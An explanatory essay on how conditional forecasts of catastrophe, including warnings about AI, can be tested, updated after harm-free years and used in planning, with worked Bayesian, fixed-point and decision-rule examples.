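# Conditional Forecasts of AI Catastrophe as Inputs to Planning

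## What a conditional catastrophe forecast is

A conditional forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, if a given condition holds. An unconditional forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, all things considered. Many warnings of severe harm are conditional, including those about pandemics, floods, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies use these warnings to decide what to prepare for, often long before anyone can check whether they were right.

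Suppose one analyst writes, "This AI system will cause a disaster by the end of 2030," and another writes, "If a company releases a system with this capability and no safeguards, disaster is likely." They express a similar worry, but only the first analyst predicts that a disaster will happen.

The first analyst is right only if the company releases the system, the safeguards are missing or fail, nobody intervenes, and the disaster happens before 2031. If 2031 arrives without a disaster, she was wrong, even if the company never released the system. The second analyst forecast only one of these steps and took no position on whether any company will release such a system. If none does, the absence of a disaster doesn't affect his claim. If one does and no disaster follows, that is evidence against his claim but doesn't refute it, because he wrote "likely" and not "certain".

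A line of probability theory connects the two claims. Write D for the disaster and R for a release without safeguards:

P(D) = P(D | R) × P(R) + P(D | not R) × P(not R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disaster has an 80% chance after such a release and a 1% chance otherwise, and that the release itself has a 5% chance. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.04 + 0.0095, or about 5%. So a person can consistently believe that disaster is likely if the company releases the system and unlikely overall. The chance of disaster without the release matters too, because if it were also 80%, the second analyst's warning would be true but would give the company no reason to hold back.

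### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Epidemiologists have had to think carefully about the conditions their predictions depend on, because people who hear that an epidemic is coming change what they do, which changes the epidemic. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) set out the usual distinction between a forecast, which is an unconditional prediction, and a scenario projection, which predicts what would happen if a set of conditions held. People who make scenario projections do not usually estimate how probable those conditions are.

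Runge and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts, like projections, rest on assumptions, for instance about social behaviour or public policy, which can make the two hard to tell apart. They differ in how the modeller treats doubt about those assumptions. A forecaster tries to include that doubt in the answer, so the final probability distribution already allows for the chance that the government closes schools. A modeller who makes projections runs the model once with the closures and once without.

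A recent outbreak provides an example. By mid-July 2026, health authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had counted 2,073 cases of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* projects the total to January 2027 under three assumptions. The total reaches about 2,435 if growth levels off quickly, about 3,508 if it slows more gradually, and about 10,839 if cases keep arriving at the recent rate. The paper calls these "conditional planning scenarios rather than calibrated predictions", so none of the three is meant to be the forecast. A health ministry could still use the largest to decide how many treatment beds to have ready. The numbers are also still open to criticism, even though they are conditional. The two lower curves start from 1,992 and 2,024 cases, fewer than the authorities had already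 counted, and the paper acknowledges that these models had projected too few cases in earlier checks.

Each of the three totals is a projection, which is a model's output under assumed conditions, whether or not those conditions are expected to hold. The story behind each total is a scenario, a course of events described to help people examine choices, with or without a probability.

According to Runge and colleagues, projections can be combined into a proper forecast if their scenarios together cover the full uncertainty about the quantities that matter most and someone assigns each scenario a probability to use as its weight. Modellers often don't do this. Climate scientists project warming along several paths of carbon emissions without estimating how likely each path is. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub pooled the work of several modelling teams during the pandemic. When Runge and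 colleagues sorted 17 rounds of its scenarios by purpose, they classified none as forecasting.

Part of the reason is that unconditional forecasts of an epidemic quickly become unreliable. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of the Hub, puts their practical limit at a few weeks, partly because nobody knows how human action will affect transmission. It suggests that projections under defined conditions may stay realistic for longer. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the disease-intelligence company Airfinity similarly forecasts one month ahead and, for longer periods, simulates scenarios that include possible policy changes.

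Studies differ in how they use terms such as "forecast", "projection" and "scenario". *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, a 2026 study of chickenpox in Nanjing, reserves "forecast" for a prediction that its authors have checked against data and "projection" for a conditional prediction that nobody can check yet. In *Projection scenarios of body mass index (2013–2030) for Public Health Planning*, a study from Quebec, scenarios describe plausible futures without numbers, and projections quantify them. It is therefore safer to check whether a warning states a condition than to rely on its label.

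### Planning assumptions and reasonable worst cases

A planning input is any forecast, projection or scenario that somebody uses to choose preparations. It need not describe what planners expect to happen. The UK government relies on one type in particular, the reasonable worst case, to decide how much to prepare for a risk. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after highly unlikely extremes are set aside. Under guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials should write a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk to inform contingency planning.

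In the register's pandemic scenario, for example, an unknown pathogen spreads and half the population falls ill. The one-half figure is a planning assumption, a value that planners fix within a scenario so that a hospital or a water company can work out, say, how many staff might be off sick at once. The UK government says the real share could be higher or lower, and puts the chance of such a pandemic at 5–25% over five years.

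The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) follows a similar method. The agency says its worst-case scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", then estimates the percentage chance that each will occur at least once in five years. These statements are consistent because only the percentage is a forecast, not the description of the scenario. The forecast is unconditional, since the agency counts current and likely future mitigations among its evidence.

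Suppose five years pass with no pandemic. If the estimate of 5–25% was right, the chance of this was 75–95%. A non-event (when the forecast harm does not occur in the period considered) is therefore weak evidence against an estimate of this size. The UK's worst-case figure for swine flu deaths in 2009, which official inquiries later examined, was also a planning number.

### Conditional, improbable and untestable

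A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory must be falsifiable to be scientific. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, and the astronomers who tested this in 1919 could have found that it did not. Popper complained that psychoanalysis, by contrast, could accommodate any human behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, so that nobody could rescue it afterwards by changing the terms.

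Conditional statements can meet this standard. Popper thought they were the normal form of prediction in natural science: "If X takes place, then Y will take place". An unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, combines conditional predictions with a claim that their conditions hold. Popper argued that this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, which the solar system is and modern society is not. On that view, the analyst who wrote "by the end of 2030" made the less defensible forecast. But her colleague's conditional forecast has less support than the ones Popper described, because those come from scientific laws and nobody has a well-tested law linking an AI capability to a disaster.

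Improbability is a separate property, and the word can be confusing because it may describe either a claim or the event the claim is about. A bold claim is improbable and easy to test. For example, "A cyberattack will black out Rotterdam next March" is almost certainly false, and by April everyone will know. Popper valued improbable claims because the more a claim rules out, the less probable it is and the more ways it can fail. But a claim that some event is improbable is very hard to test. The upper edge of the UK Health Security Agency's lowest likelihood band, for example, is a 0.2% chance over five years. Five years without the event would be consistent with that estimate, and even the event itself would not strictly refute it. To check such an estimate, an analyst needs many similar ones or a very long wait.

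A conditional forecast can be tested while its condition holds. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* reports that evaluators of the Scenario Modeling Hub had an average of 22 weeks to compare a set of projections with what happened before some change, such as a more transmissible variant, invalidated the assumptions behind them.

A conditional forecast cannot be compared with what happened if its condition never comes about. Imperial College London projected that millions would die of COVID-19 without social distancing. The US and UK governments then took significant action and, as *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* recounts, the epidemic departed from the worst-case path. The lower death toll by itself can neither refute nor confirm a projection about a world without distancing. Insofar as the projection helped prompt that action, it was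 also a self-defeating forecast, one that fails to come true because people act on it.

A forecaster can be blamed for being vague, though not for a condition that never came about. Suppose the second analyst never explains what he means by "no safeguards", and a company releases its system with a crude filter on dangerous requests. If nothing happens, he can say the filter was a safeguard, and if disaster follows, he can say it wasn't. His forecast also has no date, so a year without a disaster can't prove it wrong. Popper rejected a rival standard, verifiability, partly because it would admit statements with the same flaw as scientific. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which no failed search can disprove because there might still be unicorns somewhere else.

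Deciding in advance what would count against a theory is harder than Popper made it sound. Imre Lakatos argued that if astronomers had failed to find Neptune where Newton's theory placed it, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, and kept the theory. Scientists routinely protect good theories this way. A forecaster who explains away one awkward result may be doing the same, so a refusal to name any result that would count against the forecast is a better reason for suspicion.

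### The dispute over AI

Warnings about AI differ considerably on these points. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm, for example more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, if business continued as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", they still put the probability above 10% for some risks, including weapons and cyberattacks. These forecasts specify a period, a threshold and a condition, although people may well disagree in 2031 about whether the business-as-usual condition was met.

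*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its central sentence, which the blogger segyges quotes in full in *counting arguments and ai*, says that if anyone builds such a system "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The sentence gives no date, and "remotely like" leaves room for argument, but the forecast is falsifiable because it would be refuted if people were still alive after such a system was built. Unfortunately, that test can only come after the decision that the warning should inform.

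People disagree about how much weight such warnings deserve before their condition is met. Defenders hold that the warnings guide preparation and that quiet years before then do not refute them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted, recommends this kind of planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners develop responses without waiting for agreement on probabilities. Planning for AGI involves deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, probabilities or values. The report also calls for triggers that planners fix in advance. A developer's version of a trigger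 is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated safety measure if an AI system shows a stated capability. But Sarma and colleagues concede that nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived.

Critics reply that all this shields the warnings from evidence, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make that charge in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The two camps do not always mean the same thing by "unfalsifiable". *Falsifiability is not symmetric*, an online forum post, contrasts two senses of the word. It can describe a theory that allows every outcome, such as one on which the sky could be green or not green, or it can be shorthand for saying that two theories make the same predictions. If a warning about superintelligence and a reassurance about it differ only over what happens once somebody builds one, then evidence from before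 that point cannot favour either.

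## What can be learned when the harm does not come

In March, a hydrologist tells a town, "If the river rises above five metres this spring, there is a 70% chance that the high street will flood." By mid-May the high street is still dry, and some residents conclude that she was wrong. She may have been, but there are four other possible explanations for the dry street, and what the town should do next year depends on which is true.

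### Five explanations

If the river never reached five metres, the condition never held, and the town knows no more about what a five-metre river would do than it did in March. Anyone can check whether the river reached that height by reading the gauge, because the hydrologist specified a number.

Or perhaps the river did pass five metres, but residents had heard the warning and built a wall of sandbags that held. The best evidence is physical. If the water left a mark on the sandbags above street level, it would have reached the shops without them, but if the sandbags stayed dry, they made no difference. An investigator can also compare the town with a village downstream that built no wall. That comparison is rarely exact, since the village may lie lower and the wall may have sent more water towards it. Much of the argument over Y2K, the date bug that programmers spent the late 1990s fixing,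 is about such comparisons.

It is also only May, and snow is still melting in the hills, so the flood may still come. The hydrologist's forecast covers only the period up to the end of spring, so nobody can offer this explanation after that. If the warning had been that the street will flood "sooner or later", people could always offer it.

Chance is harder to rule out. A 70% forecast of flooding leaves a 30% chance that the street stays dry, so one spring without a flood is unsurprising even if the river passed five metres, nobody built a wall and the forecaster's figure was exactly right. Repeated forecasts make chance easier to rule out. Suppose she gave the same warning to ten towns on ten unconnected rivers, every river passed its mark, no town built defences, and only one town flooded. If 70% were the right figure, at most one flood in ten towns would occur about once in 7,000 tries,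 so her figure is almost certainly too high.

The remaining explanation is that the true chance was well below 70%, so the forecast was wrong. Investigators can discover this without waiting for more floods by checking her reasoning. If her map puts the high street half a metre too low, the forecast was faulty whether or not the street flooded. But if the water rose just as her model predicted and stopped a few centimetres below the kerb, the near miss is some evidence in her favour.

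Several of these explanations can be true at once. The river may have barely passed five metres, the sandbags may have helped a little, and her figure may have been somewhat too high. A forecaster has an interest in which explanation people accept, so she should state beforehand which gauge she will use, when the forecast ends and what counts as a flood defence.

A warning that an AI system would cause harm if released without safeguards is harder to check than a warning that a village would flood without sandbags. "Without safeguards" is a vaguer condition than "without sandbags", and there is seldom an unprotected case to compare, because a company tends to release much the same system everywhere. Testers can partly make up for this by running the system in a closed setting with its safeguards switched off, which is roughly equivalent to checking how high the water rose against the sandbags.

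### What five quiet years are worth

Arithmetic can partly determine how much someone should change their mind when a catastrophe does not happen. An example with invented numbers compares two views about AI systems with some dangerous capability. On the worried view, once such a system is in use, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% a year without safeguards and 2% a year with them. On the sceptical view, it is 0.1% a year either way. An observer initially gives each view a probability of 50%. The example assumes that a catastrophe would leave many people alive to observe it.

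Five years pass without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has the observer multiply her odds by a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(five quiet years | worried view) / P(five quiet years | sceptical view)

If a system was in use without safeguards, the probability of five harm-free years was 0.8⁵, or about 33%, on the worried view and 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, on the sceptical one. The odds on the worried view therefore fall from 1:1 to about 1:3, which gives it a probability of 25%. The same calculation gives quite different answers under different conditions.

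| Conditions during the five years | Chance of five quiet years, worried view | Chance of five quiet years, sceptical view | Worried view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in use without safeguards | 33% | 99.5% | 25% |
| System in use with safeguards | 90% | 99.5% | 48% |
| No such system in use | Same on both views | Same on both views | 50% |

So what an observer should conclude from the absence of harm depends on whether safeguards were in place. About 58 quiet years with safeguards should shift her estimate as much as five quiet years without them. If she thinks it equally likely that the safeguards were on throughout or off throughout, her estimate should end up at 38%.

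She does learn something about the safeguards. Suppose she considers a third, gloomier view, on which the danger is 20% a year and safeguards do nothing. If she starts by giving each view equal probability, then after five quiet years with safeguards the gloomier view falls to about 15%, while the worried view rises to 41% and the sceptical view to 45%. The quiet years count heavily against the idea that the danger is great and the safeguards are useless. But they barely help her decide whether the safeguards worked or there was never much danger, which is usually what people are arguing about.

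Critics of AI warnings may find the last row of the table the most annoying, because the probability of the worried view stays at 50% however long the wait. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the worried view either. An observer who began at 5% would stay at 5%, and her starting figure has to come from some other argument. The worried view may also have implications that she can check sooner. For instance, if its supporters think that minor accidents would normally precede a catastrophe, then weaker systems running for years without minor accidents are evidence against the worried view.

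Years without a catastrophe also count most against the forecasts that put the risk highest. The view that the danger without safeguards is only 2% a year would still have a 48% probability of being correct after five such years without them. A catastrophe would be far more informative than its absence. If one happened in the first year without safeguards, the probability that the worried view is correct would rise from 50% to 99.5%.

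### Warnings that keep failing to come true

People often repeat their warnings, and each one that passes without incident makes the next easier to dismiss. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that dismissing the later warnings is often a mistake. He imagines a patient whose doctor warns that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor warns him not to take more, but he takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, ignoring a new warning each time, and is still fine. By now he considers the doctor a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

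The doctor said, correctly, that nobody knew whether 250 mg was safe. He never predicted that it would kill anyone. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety advocates make the same mistake as the patient. In the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest AI systems, some of these critics argued that advocates had discredited themselves by worrying about smaller systems that turned out to be safe.

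His other main example is the fear among some commentators that each new type of weapon the United States sent to Ukraine might provoke Russia to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose the chance is 2% per weapon type under one theory and zero under another, and someone starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. After three types of weapon and no nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory has fallen only to 48.5%, and that of the second has risen to 51.5%.

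Alexander recognises that people could abuse this argument. He invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. A listener who had thought the chance close to zero hears her put it at 90% and settles midway, at about 45%. Three uneventful Republican terms should then lower the listener's estimate to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, the same three terms would barely change the estimate. Alexander also thinks her warning differs in kind from the doctor's, because any drug is toxic at some dose and the danger rises with the dose, whereas nothing guarantees that a party will eventually overthrow democracy.

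His readers found the weak point in that distinction. Everyone agrees that a large enough dose of a drug is poisonous, but people dispute whether AI must become catastrophic at some level of capability. An argument that assumes such a threshold will not persuade anyone who doubts that it exists. Alexander himself claims only that it would be surprising if AI never became able to help terrorists or hack important systems. That is plausible, but it falls well short of the disasters that many warnings describe. The danger also doesn't have to rise at every step, because people who have lived with one generation of AI systems may be better at containing the next, whereas the patient gets no better at surviving the drug.

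Readers also complained that the argument includes no criterion for when to give up. If every safe dose can be explained as falling below the threshold, a doctor who is wrong about the drug could keep warning forever. The complaint is a fair criticism of the essay, but the doctor can solve the problem by stating at the start how the probability is spread across possible thresholds.

Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, thinks each of those days equally likely, and gives the remaining 1% to the event never happening. After 990 days without the event, only 1% of her original 99% is left, which is 0.99%. The 1% she gave to its never happening is unchanged. The two are now almost equal, so she should be about 50% sure that the event will happen in the remaining 10 days.

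| Quiet days so far | Belief that it will happen by day 1,000 | Chance that it happens the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | – |

For most of the period she has little reason to change her mind, so an opponent who mocks her on day 500 does so too early. Her belief falls sharply in the last hundred days. By day 990 she should be much less sure that the event will happen at all, but much more worried that it will happen the next day, because the chance of that has risen fiftyfold.

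A forecaster who keeps postponing her deadline should still lose confidence as time passes without harm. Suppose she is 99% sure that a danger is real, and thinks that a real danger would have a 99% chance of striking within any 1,000 days. She could announce a new 1,000-day warning every morning without contradicting herself, but her confidence that the danger is real should fall to about 50% after 990 days without harm, and to about 1% after 2,000. If she repeats the warning with the same confidence after that, she is ignoring the evidence.

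A drug's effects depend on the dose, so a week in which the patient takes no pills reveals nothing about them. Someone who warns about AI could likewise spread her probability of disaster over levels of capability instead of over dates. Her critics would then have to accept that years in which developers build nothing more capable are no evidence against her. She would have to accept that her probability should fall each time people use a new level of capability widely without disaster.

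### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In the discussion so far, the warning has not affected the danger, apart from the sandbags. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, argued that predictions influence the events they predict only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, but a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent can make it insolvent if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Merton mentioned the opposite case, the self-defeating forecast, in a footnote and called it a "suicidal prophecy", but his essay concentrates on prophecies that fulfil themselves. Some critics fear that warnings about AI may be self-fulfilling.

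Merton observed that a self-fulfilling prophecy perpetuates a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right all along. A self-defeating forecast allows the reverse error, in which a sceptic cites the absence of harm as proof that there was never any danger, when people averted the harm because they believed the forecaster.

A forecaster can sometimes allow in advance for how people will react to a forecast, and publish a number that comes true anyway. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts both showed this in 1954. They were replying to the kind of pessimism that the economist Oskar Morgenstern had expressed in 1928. He held that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative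 Prediction*, 2023).

An epidemic shows how. Suppose 60% of a population would fall ill if nobody published a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast leads people to take enough care to prevent half a point of illness. If f is the forecast and R(f) is the share who then fall ill,

R(f) = 60% − 0.5 × f

If a forecaster predicts publicly that 60% of people will fall ill, only 30% do. If she publishes 30%, people relax and 45% fall ill. If she publishes 40%, 40% fall ill, and the forecast is correct even though it changed what happened. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

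Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a fixed point exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal at some point, and there the forecast comes true.

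The proof depends on that unbroken line. Suppose a government closes schools whenever the published forecast is 30% or more. With schools open, 50% of people fall ill, and with schools closed, 10% do. Every forecast below 30% then leads to 50%, every forecast of 30% or more leads to 10%, and no published number can be right. Real institutions often act at thresholds like this. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the mathematics has withstood several challenges, but that some critics think continuity is too unlike social life for the result to apply often. One of the challenges, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), is described in its subtitle as a refutation. Another objection is that people and votes come in whole numbers, so no real line is unbroken. That seems minor for a percentage of several million people, where the gaps are tiny,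 but the jump from 50% to 10% in the school example is a more serious problem.

A forecaster must also find the right number, which is harder than knowing that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would need to know everything in R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the epidemic example, if people are half as responsive as the forecaster assumes, a forecast of 40% leads to 50%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even in an economy that is otherwise well behaved.

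Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about groups that learn from their mistakes. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If hermits hear that nobody else will help prevent a disaster, they will help, so a forecast of general inaction can defeat itself. In his model, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is, provided that a significant share of people are hermits and everyone revises their expectations after each error. This holds even though the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe her.

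Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that continuity is unnecessary if a forecaster may vary her forecasts at random. She can then always make them match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In the school example, she could announce 29.9% in half of all outbreaks and 30.1% in the other half. Schools would close half the time, and on average 30% of people would fall ill, which matches her average forecast. An algorithm can find such a policy without knowing how people will react. It makes a long series of forecasts, adjusts its rule after each outcome, and finally picks at random among all the rules it has used.

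Perdomo warns that forecasts of this type can match outcomes on average but explain none of the variation in those outcomes. The forecaster in the school example is right on average but off by about 20 percentage points every time. The method's error also shrinks only over many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, so it can't be used for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### When accuracy is the wrong aim

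In the epidemic example, the accurate forecast of 40% left more people ill than the inaccurate forecast of 60% did. Nicholas Record and Andrew Pershing examined this conflict with a fuller model in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*. They started from the standard equations for an epidemic, which divide people into those who can still catch the disease, those who have it, and those who have recovered or died. Normally the rate of contact between people is fixed. Record and Pershing let it drift towards a level K that falls as the news gets worse:

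K = 1 − 0.8x²

Here x is the share of the population infected now or, in a second version, the share that a forecaster expects to be infected at the peak. Another parameter sets how quickly people adjust. Compared with no response, quick adjustment lowered the peak by about 8% when people followed current infections and by about 12% when they followed the forecast. The forecast also gave people more time, so those who took about ten time units to adjust achieved most of the reduction if they followed it, but almost none if they followed current infections.

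This model also has a fixed point. With no response, 67% of the population is infected at the peak. A forecast of about 59% would come true, because people who believed it and reacted at once would cut their contacts just enough to lower the peak from 67% to 59%, which is the 12% reduction.

Record and Pershing then made the forecasts wrong on purpose, multiplying them by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. If people reacted fast enough, overestimates lowered the peak further and underestimates raised it. If people reacted very slowly, the errors hardly mattered. They conclude that accuracy is only part of what makes a forecast good, and they ask whether a more alarming forecast might sometimes be better than an accurate one. Their model can't be used to settle that question, because it leaves out the downsides of staying at home and people in it keep believing the forecaster however often she exaggerates.

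Real people may stop believing the hydrologist even when she didn't exaggerate, because a warning that leads to successful preparations can look just like a false alarm. This is called the preparedness paradox. The official who paid for the sandbags may also face complaints about waste. In the earlier epidemic example, if people become half as responsive after one averted outbreak, the same published forecast of 60% leads to 45% falling ill the next time, instead of 30%.

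The paradox is also a convenient excuse, since any forecaster whose predicted disaster did not happen can claim to have prevented it. To support the claim, she needs evidence that people changed their behaviour because of her warning and that the change was large enough to matter. The order of events helps with the first. If residents ordered the sandbags a month before the hydrologist spoke, her warning didn't cause the order. Showing that the change was large enough requires evidence like the waterline or the unprotected village.

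A forecaster could keep people from reacting to her predictions by sealing them in an envelope. That would test her skill well, but withholding a flood warning this way would be indefensible. Making the forecast conditional is more practical. If a teacher tells a student "You will fail", the forecast may be wrong because the student then studies. If she says "You will fail unless you study", studying can no longer make the forecast wrong, but it leaves the forecast untested.

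She can make her forecast more testable by covering both cases: "If you don't study, you will probably fail, and if you study for three hours a day, you will probably pass." If the student does either, one of the two predictions can be checked. The worried view in the earlier calculation also covered both cases, putting the yearly danger at 20% without safeguards and 2% with them. If catastrophes occurred at a rate near 20% a year with safeguards in place, its supporters would have been wrong about the safeguards, even if they were right about the danger without them.

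### Harms that leave no observers

Extinction raises a separate problem because nobody would be left to observe it. Anyone who asks whether humanity survived the past five years will find that it did, even if the risk was 20% a year rather than 0.1%. Some people who study these risks conclude that survival is no evidence about how large the risk was, since they could not have observed anything else. On that reasoning, if the catastrophe in the earlier example is extinction, the observer's probability should still be 50% after five years without safeguards or a catastrophe.

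Opponents reply that survival was much less likely on one view than on the other, which is all Bayes' rule requires for an update. They compare the observer to a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could never have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence about whether they were trying to hit him. On this reasoning, the observer should lower her estimate to 25%, just as she would for any other catastrophe.

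The opponents seem to have the better case when the observer was alive at the start. She could have written down her probabilities then, along with what she would conclude if she was still alive five years later, and her survival gives her no reason to change those conclusions. The argument is harder to settle for the distant past, because nobody existed before humanity to write down probabilities that it would appear and last. For the next few years of AI, the choice between the two views often matters little. If safeguards hold the risk to 2% a year, the observer's probability after five quiet years would be 50% on one view and 48% on the other.

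## How a plan can use a forecast that cannot be tested

A planner who has to act this year rarely cares whether the probability of a catastrophe is 48% or 50%. She needs to know whether it is high enough to justify the cost of doing something. The usual rule is to act if

reduction in probability × loss > cost

Suppose a flood would cost the hydrologist's town £1 million, and £20,000 worth of sandbags would lower the chance of a flood this spring from 10% to 4%. That reduction of six percentage points saves £60,000 on average, so the town should buy the sandbags. It can decide this without finding out whether the 10% was right. But if the true chance was 1%, and the sandbags lowered it to 0.4%, they saved only £6,000 on average, which is less than they cost.

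To apply the rule, a planner needs the chance of harm with and without the action. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can't learn from a 20% forecast of some event whether anything she does would change that figure. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook would differ under another policy. The condition makes a forecast more useful for planning, even though it also makes the forecast harder to check.

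### Three options and two worlds

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which action the planner is considering. A government doesn't know whether advanced AI is dangerous. If it is, doing nothing leads to a disaster that costs 1,000 units. Preparing costs 2 units and halves the damage. Halting development costs 50 units and prevents the disaster.

| Option | Loss in the dangerous world | Loss in the safe world |
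|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Prepare | 502 | 2 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 |

If p is the probability of the dangerous world, the expected loss is 1,000p from doing nothing, 500p + 2 from preparing, and 50 from halting. Preparing therefore beats doing nothing when p is above 0.4% (500p > 2), and halting beats preparing only when p is above 9.6% (500p > 48).

| Probability of the dangerous world | Do nothing | Prepare | Halt | Best option |
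|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 50 | Do nothing |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 50 | Prepare |
| 5% | 50 | 27 | 50 | Prepare |
| 20% | 200 | 102 | 50 | Halt |

Someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 9% should both prepare but not halt. So planners can often act without settling on a number, as long as they know whether the danger is above or below the threshold for each action.

Planners still need some estimate of how probable the danger is. People sometimes defend an alarming forecast by calling it a planning input rather than a prediction. That is a fair answer to someone who complains that the forecast harm never happened, but it doesn't justify any particular plan. To justify preparing, the forecaster has to persuade people that the probability of the danger is above 0.4%, and arguing that nobody can rule it out may be enough. A halt requires persuading them that the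 probability is above 9.6%, which is much harder if nobody can test the forecast.

The thresholds also depend on the costs and on how much damage preparation prevents. If a halt costs 200 instead of 50, it beats preparing only when the danger is more than 39.6% likely. If preparation prevents a tenth of the damage instead of half, it isn't worthwhile below 2%, and a halt becomes the best option above about 5.3%. If the disaster costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, both thresholds fall to a tenth of their original values, so a halt becomes the best option at just under 1%.

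Critics of AI warnings tend to worry most about that last change. Someone who describes a terrible enough disaster can apparently justify any expense, however unlikely the disaster is. The planner's best protection is to ask how much the proposed action would reduce the disaster's probability. People usually know no more about how to prevent a far-fetched disaster than about how likely it is, and some proposed remedies might make it more likely.

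### Choosing without a probability

Some people think any probability for an unprecedented event is made up, and would prefer a decision rule that doesn't use one. Minimax regret is a well-known example. An option's regret in a possible world is how much worse it turns out than the best option in that world. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the possible worlds is smallest.

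| Option | Regret in the dangerous world | Regret in the safe world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Prepare | 452 | 2 | 452 |
| Halt | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The minimax regret choice is the halt. If the halt turns out to be unnecessary, the government has lost 50, but if it only prepares and the danger is real, it loses 452 more than it had to. A government with no idea whether the danger is real might reasonably want to limit its worst mistake to 50, especially if nobody would recover from the disaster.

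However, the rule would require the halt even if the chance of danger were one in a million. The expected loss from doing nothing would be 0.001, and the loss from the halt would be 50,000 times as large. A government that responded this way to twenty unrelated warnings would lose 1,000 for certain, as much as it would lose in the disaster.

The result also depends on which worlds the analysis includes. Suppose a critic adds a world in which a halt lets a less careful rival build the same system. The full disaster then happens despite the halt, causing a loss of 1,050, while preparing still limits the loss to 502. The regret of halting in that world is 548, which exceeds the largest regret of preparing (452), so the rule now selects preparing. It would do so even if everyone thought the added world was extremely unlikely.

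Adding an option that nobody wants can have the same effect. Suppose someone adds "race ahead" to the original table, and it loses 2,000 in the dangerous world and gains 500 in the safe one. The largest regret is now 550 for halting and 502 for preparing, so the rule again switches to preparing. A government's choice between halting and preparing shouldn't depend on whether someone has suggested a reckless alternative.

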